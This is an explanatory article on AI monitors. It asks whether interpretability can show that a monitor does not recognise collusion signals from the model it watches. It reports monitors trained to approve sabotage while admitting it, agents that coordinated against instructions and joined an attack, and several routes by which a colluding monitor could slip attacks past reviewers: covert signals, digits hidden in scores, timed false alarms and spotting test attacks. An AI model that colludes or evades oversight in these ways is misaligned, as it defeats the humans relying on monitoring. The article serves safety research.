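# Using interpretability to rule out recognition of collusion signals in AI monitors

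## What is an AI monitor, and how could it collude with the model it watches?

An AI monitor is a model that reads what another AI model does and reports how suspicious it looks. Developers want monitors because AI models increasingly work as agents that write and run code, browse the internet and operate other software, often for long stretches with nobody watching. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists what monitoring can catch: mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A detection can then trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review.

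Because the monitor is also an AI model, it might recognise an attack and still let it through, which is roughly what collusion means. A monitor that outputs only a score seems able to do harm only by letting attacks through. To argue that such a monitor is safe to use, it may therefore be enough to show that it does not recognise and act on signals from the model it watches. Interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, might supply this evidence, because researchers can use it to look for that recognition directly instead of waiting for it to show up in the monitor's answers.

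### One action, from proposal to verdict

The policy model is the model that does the work. Suppose a company asks it to speed up a website's login page, and it proposes a forty-line code change. Before the change takes effect, a program sends it to the monitor, along with the task description and an instruction to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the change is to be deliberately harmful. The monitor returns 12, which is below the company's threshold of 70, so the verdict is "approve" and the change takes effect.

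An hour later the policy model proposes a second change, which includes a line that lets anyone log in with a fixed password. The monitor returns 88. The verdict is "flag", so the program holds the change until a person reads it and approves or rejects it.

The company sets the threshold largely according to how many changes its reviewers can read. If the policy model proposes 2,000 changes a day and the reviewers can read 20, the threshold has to be high enough to flag only about one in a hundred harmless changes. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but flag more changes than the reviewers could read. An attack can therefore get a fairly high score, say 65, and still pass. A colluding monitor could let the fixed password through by lowering its score from 88 to below 70, without calling it harmless.

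In real systems, the monitor may read the agent's actions, the reasoning text the agent writes before it acts, or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

### Why the monitor is often a copy of the policy model

The cautious choice would be a weak monitor, such as an older, smaller model that nobody suspects of being able to collude. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objection that a sufficiently capable policy model can act in ways that a weak monitor cannot evaluate. For example, if an attack consists of six small edits in six files, each harmless alone, the monitor has to work out what they do together. However, *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that a weak monitor does better against a strong agent when it can use more computation on each case.

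Still, few models match a developer's best one, and most of those belong to competitors, so the obvious choice of monitor is a second copy of the same model. Using one frontier agent (one of the most capable available) to monitor another is already typical, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Using a copy of the policy model as the monitor closes the gap in skill but creates another problem. Both copies have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. If training gave the policy model an aim that its developers did not intend, the monitor probably has that aim too, and so has a reason to approve actions that serve it. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models systematically favour their own text when they evaluate writing. This bias falls far short of collusion,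 but it would make the monitor more lenient towards the model it watches.

### Collusion, honest mistakes and lack of skill

Rivera and colleagues say a monitor colludes when it recognises that the other model is misbehaving and still approves the action. A monitor can also approve misbehaviour because it fails to recognise it. A monitor that usually spots hardcoded passwords may miss one in a very long file, which is an honest mistake. Another may know too little cryptography to see that a changed constant makes an encryption scheme breakable, which is a lack of skill. The verdict is "approve" in all three cases, so the verdict alone doesn't show which one happened.

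A monitor can approve sabotage without colluding if it fails to notice the sabotage. In one test by Rivera and colleagues, monitors reviewed advice in which an AI model recommended an option that would undermine safety research, such as the weaker of two ways to oversee a training run. Models that had not been trained to collude approved 71 to 79 per cent of this sabotage because it was hard to spot. The researchers therefore counted an approval as collusion only when the monitor's written reasoning identified the sabotage, as judged by another model, GPT-5.4. In the example they print, a monitor they had trained to collude writes "This is sabotage", adds that it will cover for it, and then answers "no" when asked whether the AI is doing research sabotage.

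This rule depends on the monitor writing down what it has recognised. A monitor that recognised the sabotage but didn't mention it in its reasoning text would look like one that lacked the skill to spot it. Interpretability could help if it can show from the monitor's internal computation that the monitor had distinguished the sabotage from honest advice.

The distinction also affects how far a developer can rely on ordinary testing. Suppose a developer writes 200 attacks and the monitor flags 180 of them. If the 20 misses come from mistakes and lack of skill, the developer can reasonably expect the monitor to flag about nine in ten real attacks of similar kind and difficulty. A colluding monitor could flag the same 180 and then approve every attack the policy model makes, because the developer's attacks lack whatever triggers the collusion.

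### Coordination signals

A coordination signal is anything the policy model puts in its output that leads a colluding monitor to approve a harmful action. For example, the signal could be an agreed variable name, such as `heron_count`, that would look at worst a little odd to a human reviewer. When the policy model plants its fixed password in the code, it also names a counter `heron_count`, and the monitor returns a suspicion score of 12 instead of 88. A spacing habit, a phrase in a comment or the order of two functions could also serve as the signal.

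Two copies of a model might not need to communicate to agree on a signal. Each might work out which signal the other would choose, as two people who lose each other in a strange town may both head for the railway station. Whether current models can do this reliably is a separate question.

They can use a signal once they have one. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, study a card-counting game in which one agent tells another about the state of the deck through its table talk. The two have agreed in private that upbeat remarks mean the count is "hot", and the second agent bets accordingly. To anyone else at the table the remarks are just chatter. The agents collude in this game because their instructions tell them to, so it is no evidence that models would set up such a code of their own accord. (Collusion can also do without a signal: the monitors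 that Rivera and colleagues trained reacted to particular kinds of misbehaviour, some of them only in certain contexts, and needed no agreed mark from the policy model.)

AI agents have also coordinated outside such games without being asked to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated with each other, not with a monitor. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), they ran without the model that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's coding product.

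### Terms for looking inside a model and scoring what turns up

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands long. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists. These numbers are called the model's activations. A monitor's activations will be somewhat different when it reads `heron_count` than when it reads `item_count`, because the text is different. The difference matters only if it is related to approving attacks.

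A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept. Suppose a tiny network computes two numbers per token, and they are near (0.2, 1.5) when the text is about passwords and near (0.3, 0.1) otherwise. The second number then works as a password feature. In real networks, a concept rarely corresponds to a single number, so researchers look for a weighted combination of many numbers, called a direction.

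Molinari and Bettineschi use a technique that assigns a direction to every token in the model's vocabulary, and list the words that best match the activations at any point in a text. In one of their scenarios, an agent has private instructions to win certification for a biased hiring system by casting doubt on an audit. At the word "significance" in the agent's reply, the list included "misinterpret" and a Chinese word for "mislead". Neither word appeared there when the same model read the same reply under honest instructions. This is a single case chosen as an illustration, but it suggests what a feature of interest might look like.

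A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from the activations. Most probes are linear: they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results, add a constant, and output "yes" if the total is above zero. For the tiny network, weights of 0 and 1 and a constant of −0.8 would work. Text about passwords gets 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, and other text gets 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. Researchers find the weights by fitting them to labelled examples with and without the property. As Molinari and Bettineschi point out, labels exist only for tactics that somebody has anticipated, so researchers can train a probe for `heron_count` only if they already know about the herons.

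Probes, like monitors, return scores. The usual measure of how well these scores separate two groups is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Say a detector scores two harmful changes at 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful change scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless change, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

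Someone running the detector with a limited number of reviewers will care more about recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. Recall at 1% false alarms is the share of positive cases the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of negative cases. With 1,000 harmless changes (negatives) and 50 harmful ones (positives), that threshold flags 10 harmless changes. If it also flags 30 harmful ones, recall is 60%.

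The two measures can give very different results. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 harmless changes score above all 50 harmful ones because of something irrelevant, such as unusual formatting, while the other 980 score below them. The AUROC is high, at 0.98. But a threshold that allows only 10 false alarms must fall among the scores of those 20 harmless changes, so the detector misses all 50 harmful ones.

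To test whether a detection method works, researchers need a model with a known fault. A model deliberately trained to have one is called a model organism. Rivera and colleagues made theirs from two openly available models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They first trained each on invented documents about a fictional assistant that misbehaves in five specific ways and, as a monitor, approves the same five behaviors. They then trained each on sample conversations in which the assistant behaves this way. One of the five behaviors, converting distances into furlongs, is harmless. As a monitor, the assistant approves furlongs but flags other wrong units.

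After training, the monitors approved 94 to 100 per cent of the misbehaviour they were shown on four of the five behaviours, and 67 to 75 per cent on the fifth, backdoors in Python code. The original models missed 0 to 16 per cent on most of the five. Any model organism has the weakness that a fault somebody installs may look different inside the network from one that arises by accident in training. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that installing the collusion deliberately limits what their results show about collusion that arises naturally.

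Results like these could eventually go into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. For the imaginary company's monitor, the top claim might be that it can guard changes to the website's code. This would rest on a claim that the monitor flags the kinds of attacks the company has tested, with the test results attached, and a claim that it does not collude, which needs a different kind of evidence. The safety case covers only the arrangement it describes, so it would no longer apply if the company later let the monitor edit the code as well as score it.

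## Why might a monitor need less examination than the model it watches?

The imaginary company's monitor only returns a number from 0 to 100. The policy model writes code and runs commands, so it could do damage in as many ways as a dishonest programmer could. The two may be copies of one model, with the same knowledge and the same unintended aims, but the monitor can't do most of the harm that the policy model could.

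A monitor outputs much less information than the model it watches. A monitor's score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries less information than the answers to seven yes-or-no questions. A forty-line code change from the watched model might be 400 tokens long. If the model picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the change can carry as much information as the answers to about 6,600 such questions.

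A developer may be able to use a monitor safely after examining it much less thoroughly than the policy model. The argument below is reconstructed from ideas that appear separately in the literature. For example, one of the safety case sketches Anthropic published in 2024 requires only that a monitoring model not undermine oversight, and leaves aside two other kinds of sabotage.

### The argument in steps

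1. The monitor's only output is a suspicion score, and the company uses the score only to flag or approve the action.
2. Approving a harmless action does no harm.
3. Flagging an attack prevents harm, and flagging a harmless action costs a reviewer a few minutes, which is small enough to ignore. The monitor can therefore do serious harm only by approving attacks.
4. The developer has tested the monitor on attacks and knows what share it catches. The developer has decided that it can live with the misses.
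5. A monitor that catches real attacks as often as comparable test attacks does no more harm than the developer has already accepted. It can add harm only by scoring real attacks lower than comparable test attacks.
6. To do that, it needs some cue that tells real attacks from test attacks.
7. A coordination signal is one such cue. If the monitor does not recognise signals and act on them, it cannot add harm in this way.

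Most of the work is done by the claim that the monitor needs a cue. Suppose a monitor approved every third attack regardless of what was in it. It would do the same during testing, the developer would see a catch rate of about 67 per cent, and the company could look for a better monitor. Collusion survives testing only if it is selective. (Luck plays a small part as well. A monitor that catches 190 of 200 test attacks probably has a true catch rate somewhere between 91 and 97 per cent.)

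*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) describes a monitor that is selective in this way. This model organism judges the safety of nearly all transcripts accurately, but it always declares safe any transcript in which the same model helps develop bioweapons. The transcripts don't have author labels, so the cue must be in the text. A developer who tested the monitor only on transcripts from other models would find an excellent catch rate and have no reason to suspect the fault. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, trained the fault in deliberately, so the example shows only that such a monitor is possible.

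The conclusion in step 7 applies only to collusion signals. A monitor could also distinguish real attacks from test attacks without a signal, for instance if the tests look artificial, and a developer would have to address that separately.

### What a signal does to the catch rate

The chance that a given action is an attack and gets past the monitor is

P(attack) × P(approved | attack),

where the bar means "given", so that P(approved | attack) is the share of attacks the monitor approves. Whether an approved attack then does damage depends on the company's other safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for instance, describes monitoring as one of several layers of protection.

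The share of attacks that the monitor approves has two parts:

P(approved | attack) = P(collusive approval | attack) + P(honest miss | attack).

Honest misses here include both mistakes and lack of skill. Tests on attacks without a signal measure only these.

Suppose the monitor catches 95 per cent of test attacks. In real use, it recognises a signal in 60 per cent of attacks and approves all of those, but treats the rest like test attacks. Of 100 real attacks, it approves 60 because of the signal, catches 38 of the other 40 and misses 2 by mistake. Its real catch rate is therefore 38 per cent, although its catch rate in testing is still 95 per cent.

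An honest monitor would have missed 5 of the 100 attacks, and the colluding monitor misses 62, so collusion lets 57 more attacks through. In general, if *c* is the catch rate on test attacks and *s* is the share of real attacks in which the monitor recognises a signal and acts on it, the real catch rate is *c* × (1 − *s*), and collusion lets through an extra share of *c* × *s*. For the same *s*, collusion lets more extra attacks past a good monitor than a poor one, because the poor one would have missed many of them anyway.

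The formula also gives a rough way to choose between monitors. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic reviews its internal use of AI with monitors weaker than the models they watch. Suppose a weak monitor catches only 70 per cent of attacks but cannot recognise signals at all. The strong monitor with the 95 per cent test result is better only if *s* is below about 26 per cent, since 0.95 × 0.74 is about 0.70. If *s* is 60 per cent, the strong monitor catches only about 38 per cent of attacks. A developer who cannot put any limit on *s* therefore cannot tell which monitor to use.

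The 60 per cent figure is made up, and the real one would depend on both models. For example, the policy model might include the signal in 75 per cent of its attacks and the monitor might recognise it in 80 per cent of those, which gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 60 per cent. If the policy model always included the signal and the monitor always recognised it, the monitor would not catch any of the attacks.

Reliability matters a lot when a policy model needs several attacks to succeed. If a plan takes three separate harmful changes and the monitor judges each independently, all three get past an honest monitor about once in 8,000 tries (0.05³) and past the colluding monitor 24 per cent of the time (0.62³). Collusion greatly improves the attacker's chances, but the company still finds at least one of the changes in the other 76 per cent of cases. An unreliable signal may be too risky for a policy model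 that is trying to stay undetected. The independence assumption probably overstates the honest monitor's performance, since three similar attacks may all exploit the same blind spot.

Attacks are probably rare, which makes selective collusion hard to notice in ordinary use. If one in 10,000 of the company's changes is an attack, and the company makes 2,000 changes a day, it faces 73 attacks a year. An honest monitor would approve about 4 of them and the colluding monitor about 45. The colluding monitor acts on a signal in only six of every 100,000 changes it reads, so its average behaviour on the company's real traffic would look normal.

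P(attack) may change too. A policy model has less reason to avoid attacking if it can rely on the monitor's approval, and a company that trusts its monitor may give the policy model access it would otherwise have refused. A monitor that approves everything blocks no attacks, the same as having no monitor, but these effects can make a colluding monitor worse than none.

### Why the policy model is harder to clear

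To show in the same way that the policy model is safe, the company would first have to list what the model must not do. For example, it must not add a fixed password to the login page, copy the customer database to an outside server, weaken the tests that would reveal a fault, delete the logs, or write a summary that leads a manager to approve a bad design. The company could keep adding to this list indefinitely, and each item could involve different knowledge and a different plan.

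Evidence against one harmful plan in the policy model does little to rule out others. A researcher might establish that the model never represents anything like "this password will let me in later" while it edits login code, but that would not help rule out a plan to leak customer data slowly through error messages. The policy model can also act harmfully by itself, without a partner or a signal.

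In all of these plans, the monitor's part is the same: it gives a harmful change a low score. For example, the model organisms of Rivera and colleagues have to do quite different things to carry out their trained misbehaviour, from writing backdoors to giving bad research advice, but as monitors they only have to approve.

However, a monitor with only one kind of output may still use more than one mechanism to produce it. It might arrive at "approve" differently for backdoors and for bad research advice, and a search that finds one route could miss the other. The possible signals are also endless. But the narrow output gives a researcher a fixed place to start from, which the policy model doesn't. Any internal process that matters has to change the score, so the researcher can work backwards from the score and ignore whatever has no effect on it.

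### Monitors that do more than return a score

The score-only monitor is a simplification, because monitors are often agents themselves and can usually do more than output a number. Each extra ability gives the monitor another way to cause harm, which the researcher then has to rule out.

Many monitors write an explanation for the reviewer. The company's monitor might score the fixed-password change at 88 and add, "The password belongs to a test account that the build script removes before release." A reviewer with nineteen more changes to read may well believe this and approve the change. The test statistics would then record a success because the monitor flagged the attack, even though the attack went through. The developer would have to measure the catch rate after the human review instead of before it, and rule out the monitor's capacity to work out what the reviewer will believe and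 use that knowledge to mislead. That capacity is hard to isolate, since an honest explanation also requires some idea of what the reader knows.

The reasoning a monitor writes before it gives a score is less of a problem, as long as a program discards it or stores it where neither the policy model nor the reviewer relies on it.

Even a bare score can carry a message if the policy model sees it. The monitor could leave every verdict unchanged and vary only the last digit of the score, giving one harmless change a 12 and the next a 17. Each digit can carry about 3.3 bits, so 2,000 scores a day could carry about 6,600 bits, or 830 characters of plain text. The monitor could use them to pass on what it has learned about the reviewers, which would help a later attack even though no attack had received a lower score. The company can largely prevent this by showing the policy model only the verdicts,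 which carry little information because they are nearly always "approve". If it shows the scores, it also has to rule out that the monitor can encode information in them.

A monitor with tools may need more examination than one without them. The investigating agent in OpenAI's layered monitoring system can write and run code in an isolated environment, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. This helps it investigate, because running a suspicious program is often the quickest way to find out what it does. But the monitor could also do harm by running code, and how much depends on how good the isolation is. A monitor with wide access to the company's systems would need the same examination as the policy model, with the same endless list of plans to rule out. Tools can also help a monitor tell real attacks from tests. If it looks up the customer accounts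 mentioned in a code change and finds that they don't exist, it has good reason to suspect a test.

A monitor without memory judges each change separately, so it can react only to what is in the text it is given. If it keeps notes, the policy model can spread a signal over many changes that each look unremarkable. For example, the monitor might react to the variable name `heron_count` only after seeing it on three successive days. The notes could also accumulate small hints that the monitor is in real use, none of them convincing alone. A researcher who examined the monitor's activations one change at a time would probably miss both, and would also have to rule out that the monitor can carry a plan or a tally from one change to the next. A monitor that reads a very long transcript in a single pass raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

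An honest monitor needs memory to catch an attack split into six small edits, so the company can't simply do without it. Such attacks also complicate the premise that approving a harmless action does no harm. The premise holds only if "harmless" covers the action's effects in combination with earlier and later ones. A monitor that sees one edit at a time may correctly judge each edit harmless on its own and so approve all six, which together make up the attack.

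The argument fails most completely when the monitor's scores are used to train the policy model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and a training program rewards the better ones and adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. If lower suspicion scores bring higher rewards, every score affects what the policy model learns, including the scores on harmless changes. The monitor could give harmless changes a score of 8 instead of 12 when they contain `heron_count`. Over thousands of training examples, this difference would train the policy model to include that signal in its changes, even if the monitor never approved an attack.

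Using a monitor's scores in training can do damage even if the monitor is honest. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model in training for reasoning text that reveals bad intentions did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent. According to Diario TI, Anthropic says it does not train its models against the monitor it uses to look for reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in a task to collect the reward). A developer who does use the scores in training would have to rule out any tendency of the monitor to favour some harmless actions over others for reasons unrelated to suspicion, which is a much wider search than looking for signals that lead it to approve attacks.

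### False alarms that use up the reviewers' time

False alarms can do more harm than waste the few minutes that Step 3 assumes, because reviewers' time is limited and too many false alarms can hide a real attack. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on using weaker models to monitor stronger ones, tells the monitor in its prompt that only the most suspicious 1 per cent of cases go to human auditors, so flagging honest work wastes the audit budget and lets real attacks through.

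Suppose the company sends its reviewers the highest-scoring 1 per cent of its 2,000 daily changes, which is 20, and lets the rest take effect. The monitor scores the fixed-password change at 88, as an honest monitor would, but gives 20 harmless changes scores above 90 that day. The attack ranks twenty-first, so nobody reads it. The claim in step 5, that the monitor can add harm only by scoring real attacks lower, is false under this arrangement because whether an attack is reviewed depends on how it ranks against the other changes.

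With a fixed threshold, the program would hold all 21 changes, including the attack, until somebody had read them, but the reviewers might start to skim. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe cybersecurity analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and put burnout among staff in security operations centres at 71 per cent.

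A false alarm can also cause harm directly if it triggers an automatic safeguard. AISI lists critical national infrastructure as one place where developers may use AI agents. In a power grid, stopping a harmless but urgent action could be worse than letting a doubtful one through.

False alarms are probably the easiest of these problems to control. The company has few real attacks to test its monitor on, but it has 2,000 mostly harmless changes every day, and its reviewers see which flagged changes were harmless. If the monitor usually raises 20 false alarms a day and one day raises 40, somebody will notice. A monitor that always raised too many would do badly in ordinary tests. To hide an attack among false alarms, the monitor would have to raise them at the right moment, which again requires a cue. The policy model might plant that cue in a harmless change an hour before the attack.

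The search inside the monitor therefore has to cover signals that raise scores as well as signals that lower them, and harmless changes as well as attacks. If a flag automatically stops an action, the researcher would also have to rule out that the monitor can recognise when a stoppage would do the most damage.

### Test attacks that do not resemble real ones

The argument compares real attacks with test attacks, so it depends heavily on how comparable the two are. Measuring a monitor's performance is already a research field. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests that such measurements could inform how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and what kind. But a developer has few or no real attacks to use before it deploys a model, so it has to create test attacks.

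A monitor's test results depend heavily on how the developer produces the test attacks. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of successful attacks, depending on the method that produced them. A developer who had used only the most favourable method would have believed the monitor caught 99.8 per cent of successful attacks, when another equally available method gave 77 per cent.

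A gap of this size can arise without collusion. If real attacks are harder to spot than the test attacks, an honest monitor will catch fewer of them, and the developer will have accepted a risk that it never measured. If an unknown share of real attacks also carry a signal, the two uncertainties multiply. In the earlier example, where the monitor acts on a signal in 60 per cent of real attacks, a test catch rate of 99.8 per cent leads to a real one of about 40 per cent, and a test catch rate of 77 per cent leads to about 31 per cent.

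Artificial test attacks cause a second difficulty. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), the source of AISI's figures, points out that the methods for making these attacks can leave artificial features in the transcripts that affect the monitor's judgement. An honest monitor might flag a test attack because of such a feature and miss a real attack that lacks it. A colluding monitor could use the feature as its cue, flagging every attack that looks manufactured and approving the rest. For the argument to hold, the developer would have to rule out that the monitor can recognise test attacks as tests, or make them so realistic that it cannot tell them from real ones.

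Realistic tests would help with both problems, but interpretability would help only with collusion. If a monitor misses real attacks because they are harder than the test attacks, there is nothing hidden inside it for a researcher to find. Even if its activations show no sign of collusion, the developer can learn what share of real attacks it catches only by using more realistic test attacks.

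## Must a monitor be unable to recognise a signal, or only not act on it?

A monitor can recognise a coordination signal and still flag the attack that carries it. The last step of the argument is that a monitor adds no harm through signals if it does not recognise them and act on them. This leaves open whether a developer must rule out recognition as well as action. What a researcher should look for depends on the answer, because almost any monitor, honest or not, will contain some trace of the signal.

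In the earlier example of the fixed password and `heron_count`, four claims about the monitor might be true:

1. It encodes the signal: its activations contain the information that the counter has this name. A probe that tells changes with the name from changes without it would show this.
2. It recognises the signal, meaning that it treats the name as a message and not just as an odd name for a counter. To show this, a researcher would have to find a feature that responds to `heron_count` on a login page but not in bird-survey software, where the name is ordinary. The feature should also respond to other covert marks.
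3. It acts on the signal, so the message changes the score. The evidence would be the scores it gives the same attack with and without the name.
4. It would act on the signal, but only under conditions that have not yet arisen, such as a certain date or a sign that the customer accounts are real. The evidence would be the same two scores under those conditions, or a mechanism inside the network that could change the score but has not done so yet.

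The signal helps an attack through only if the monitor acts on it, now or later.

### Why the activations contain the signal

The signal is part of the text the monitor reads, so a developer cannot expect to find a monitor that doesn't encode it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, for almost all settings of the weights, two different texts give a standard language model different activations at the last token. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, none of which found two texts with the same activations.

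They then wrote a program that recovers the exact text from the activations. The activations at each position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it. The program therefore tries different tokens in the first position until the model reproduces the recorded activations, then does the same for each later position in order.

The proof also covers untrained networks with random weights. Such a network can't collude with anybody, yet its activations for `heron_count` and `item_count` differ, so encoding the difference is not by itself evidence of collusion.

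The proof has exceptions, such as models whose numbers a developer has rounded to save memory, although rounding would probably not erase a difference spread over thousands of activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the activations determine the text, but that computing the text from them efficiently is difficult. So if a linear probe fails to find `heron_count`, the monitor may still encode it in a form that the probe can't read.

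The company could keep the name out of the activations by renaming every variable before the monitor reads the code. This would still leave the spacing, the comments and the order of the functions.

### What a successful probe shows

Researchers studying how language models represent grammar faced this problem years ago. They could train a probe to read a word's part of speech from the activations, but the probe might have learned the parts of speech from its own training examples and used the activations only to identify the word.

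To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. Random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. On ELMo, an early language model, a small neural network used as a probe got 97.3 per cent of the real parts of speech right, but also 92.8 per cent of the random labels. A linear probe did almost as well on the real task, at 97.2 per cent, and much worse on the random one, at 71.2 per cent. The linear probe's result is therefore better evidence about the model. (*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is a poor comparison, because a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb while its random label never changes.)

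A control task checks how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning, but not whether the model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information about a property from the activations of BERT, a model that predicts words, and looked at how its answers changed. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label.

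Deleting the directions that encode part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy from 94 to 62 per cent. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90 per cent, so most of the damage came from losing that particular information. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing, but deleting that information left BERT's accuracy at 94 per cent. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, the same deletion lowered its accuracy by just under one percentage point, so whether a model uses a piece of information can depend on the task.

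More recent work finds the same gap in models that make judgements, which is closer to what a monitor does. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, testing them before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Probes on the activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) also finds that AI agents can encode which of several actions is worth most without reliably choosing it.

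Even a good probe may depend mostly on features that matter little to the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined the features weighted most heavily by a probe that reads whether a statement is true. Only about 12 per cent of these were also among the features to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. That overlap is far more than chance would produce, but a researcher who found a probe for `heron_count` would still know very little about whether `heron_count` affects the monitor's scores.

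### Why an honest monitor should recognise signals

An honest monitor that recognises a covert signal should raise its suspicion score. For example, if the code for a login page includes a name that refers to a count of herons, a good human reviewer might wonder who the name is meant for. A monitor that also recognises the name as a possible signal has one more reason to flag the change. A developer who required a monitor that could not recognise signals would lose useful evidence, and would probably have to choose a monitor that understands code less well.

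The best evidence on this comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. Like a coordination signal, an injection is text in the input that is meant to change what the model does. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares five ways of detecting injections from the activations of two open models, and scores successful attacks separately from failed ones. On one model, a detector trained to detect the presence of an injection separated failed attacks from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.90, but successful attacks with only 0.64. A detector that measures how far the model's attention shifts to the untrusted text did better on successful attacks (0.95) than on failed ones (0.69).

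Gupta and Tembey suggest that recognising an attack can help a model reject it. The numbers fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that a crude injection may be both easy to notice and easy to refuse. Either way, a strong internal sign of "somebody is trying to influence me" was more strongly associated with failed attacks than with successful ones, so a researcher who took it as proof that the model had given in would often be wrong.

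Recognition does not guarantee a good response either. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment on a smaller model that examined 634 turns where a probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47 per cent of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend itself. They also report results from *BASIS* (2026), a defence that uses one probe to detect whether an injection is present and another to predict whether the model will follow it. The first probe had an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting injections but only 0.707 for predicting which would succeed, compared with 0.953 for the probe trained to predict this.

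Finding a "hidden message" feature inside a monitor does not prove collusion, because an honest monitor needs something like it too. The feature could still help a researcher decide where to look next, since a monitor must somehow recognise a message to respond to it as one.

In some tasks, researchers can tell from a model's output how it treated a piece of text. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a test that inserts a question into a document the model has to translate. If the translation leaves the question out, the model ignored it. If the translation includes the question, the model treated it as ordinary text, and if the answer appears, the model followed it as an instruction. Researchers can't make these distinctions from a suspicion score. If a monitor gives 0.90 with and without `heron_count`, it may have recognised the name and disregarded it, or it may not have recognised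 it at all.

### The score with the signal and without it

What matters for safety is how much the signal changes the score of an attack:

score difference = score of the attack with the signal − score of the same attack without it.

Written as a fraction, the company's threshold of 70 is 0.70. Suppose three monitors each give the fixed-password change a score of 0.90 when the counter has an ordinary name. When the counter is named `heron_count`, the first monitor gives the change 0.20, the second 0.90 and the third 0.97.

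The company should make the same comparison on a harmless change that looks rather suspicious, such as one that lets support staff reset a customer's password. A typical harmless change with a score of 0.05 would be a poor choice, because its score has almost no room to fall. Suppose all three monitors give the password change 0.50 without the signal.

| Monitor | Attack: without → with signal | Difference | Harmless change: without → with signal | Difference |
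|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 0.90 → 0.20 | −0.70 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 |
| Unaffected | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 |
| Honest and alert | 0.90 → 0.97 | +0.07 | 0.50 → 0.62 | +0.12 |

All three monitors encode the name. The collusive monitor and the alert monitor may both recognise it as a message, and a "hidden message" feature might look much the same in each, but their scores for the attack move in opposite directions.

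Comparing the scores for the attack and the harmless change helps to explain why a score fell. The collusive monitor in the table lowers its score only for the attack, so it must have distinguished the attack from the harmless change. Suppose instead that the signal is a comment, "approved by the security team", and that it lowers both scores by 0.40. The monitor may be honest but too trusting, or it may be colluding by approving anything with the agreed signal, without checking whether it is an attack. The developer has to rule out both because the attack gets through either way, but the two problems need different fixes.

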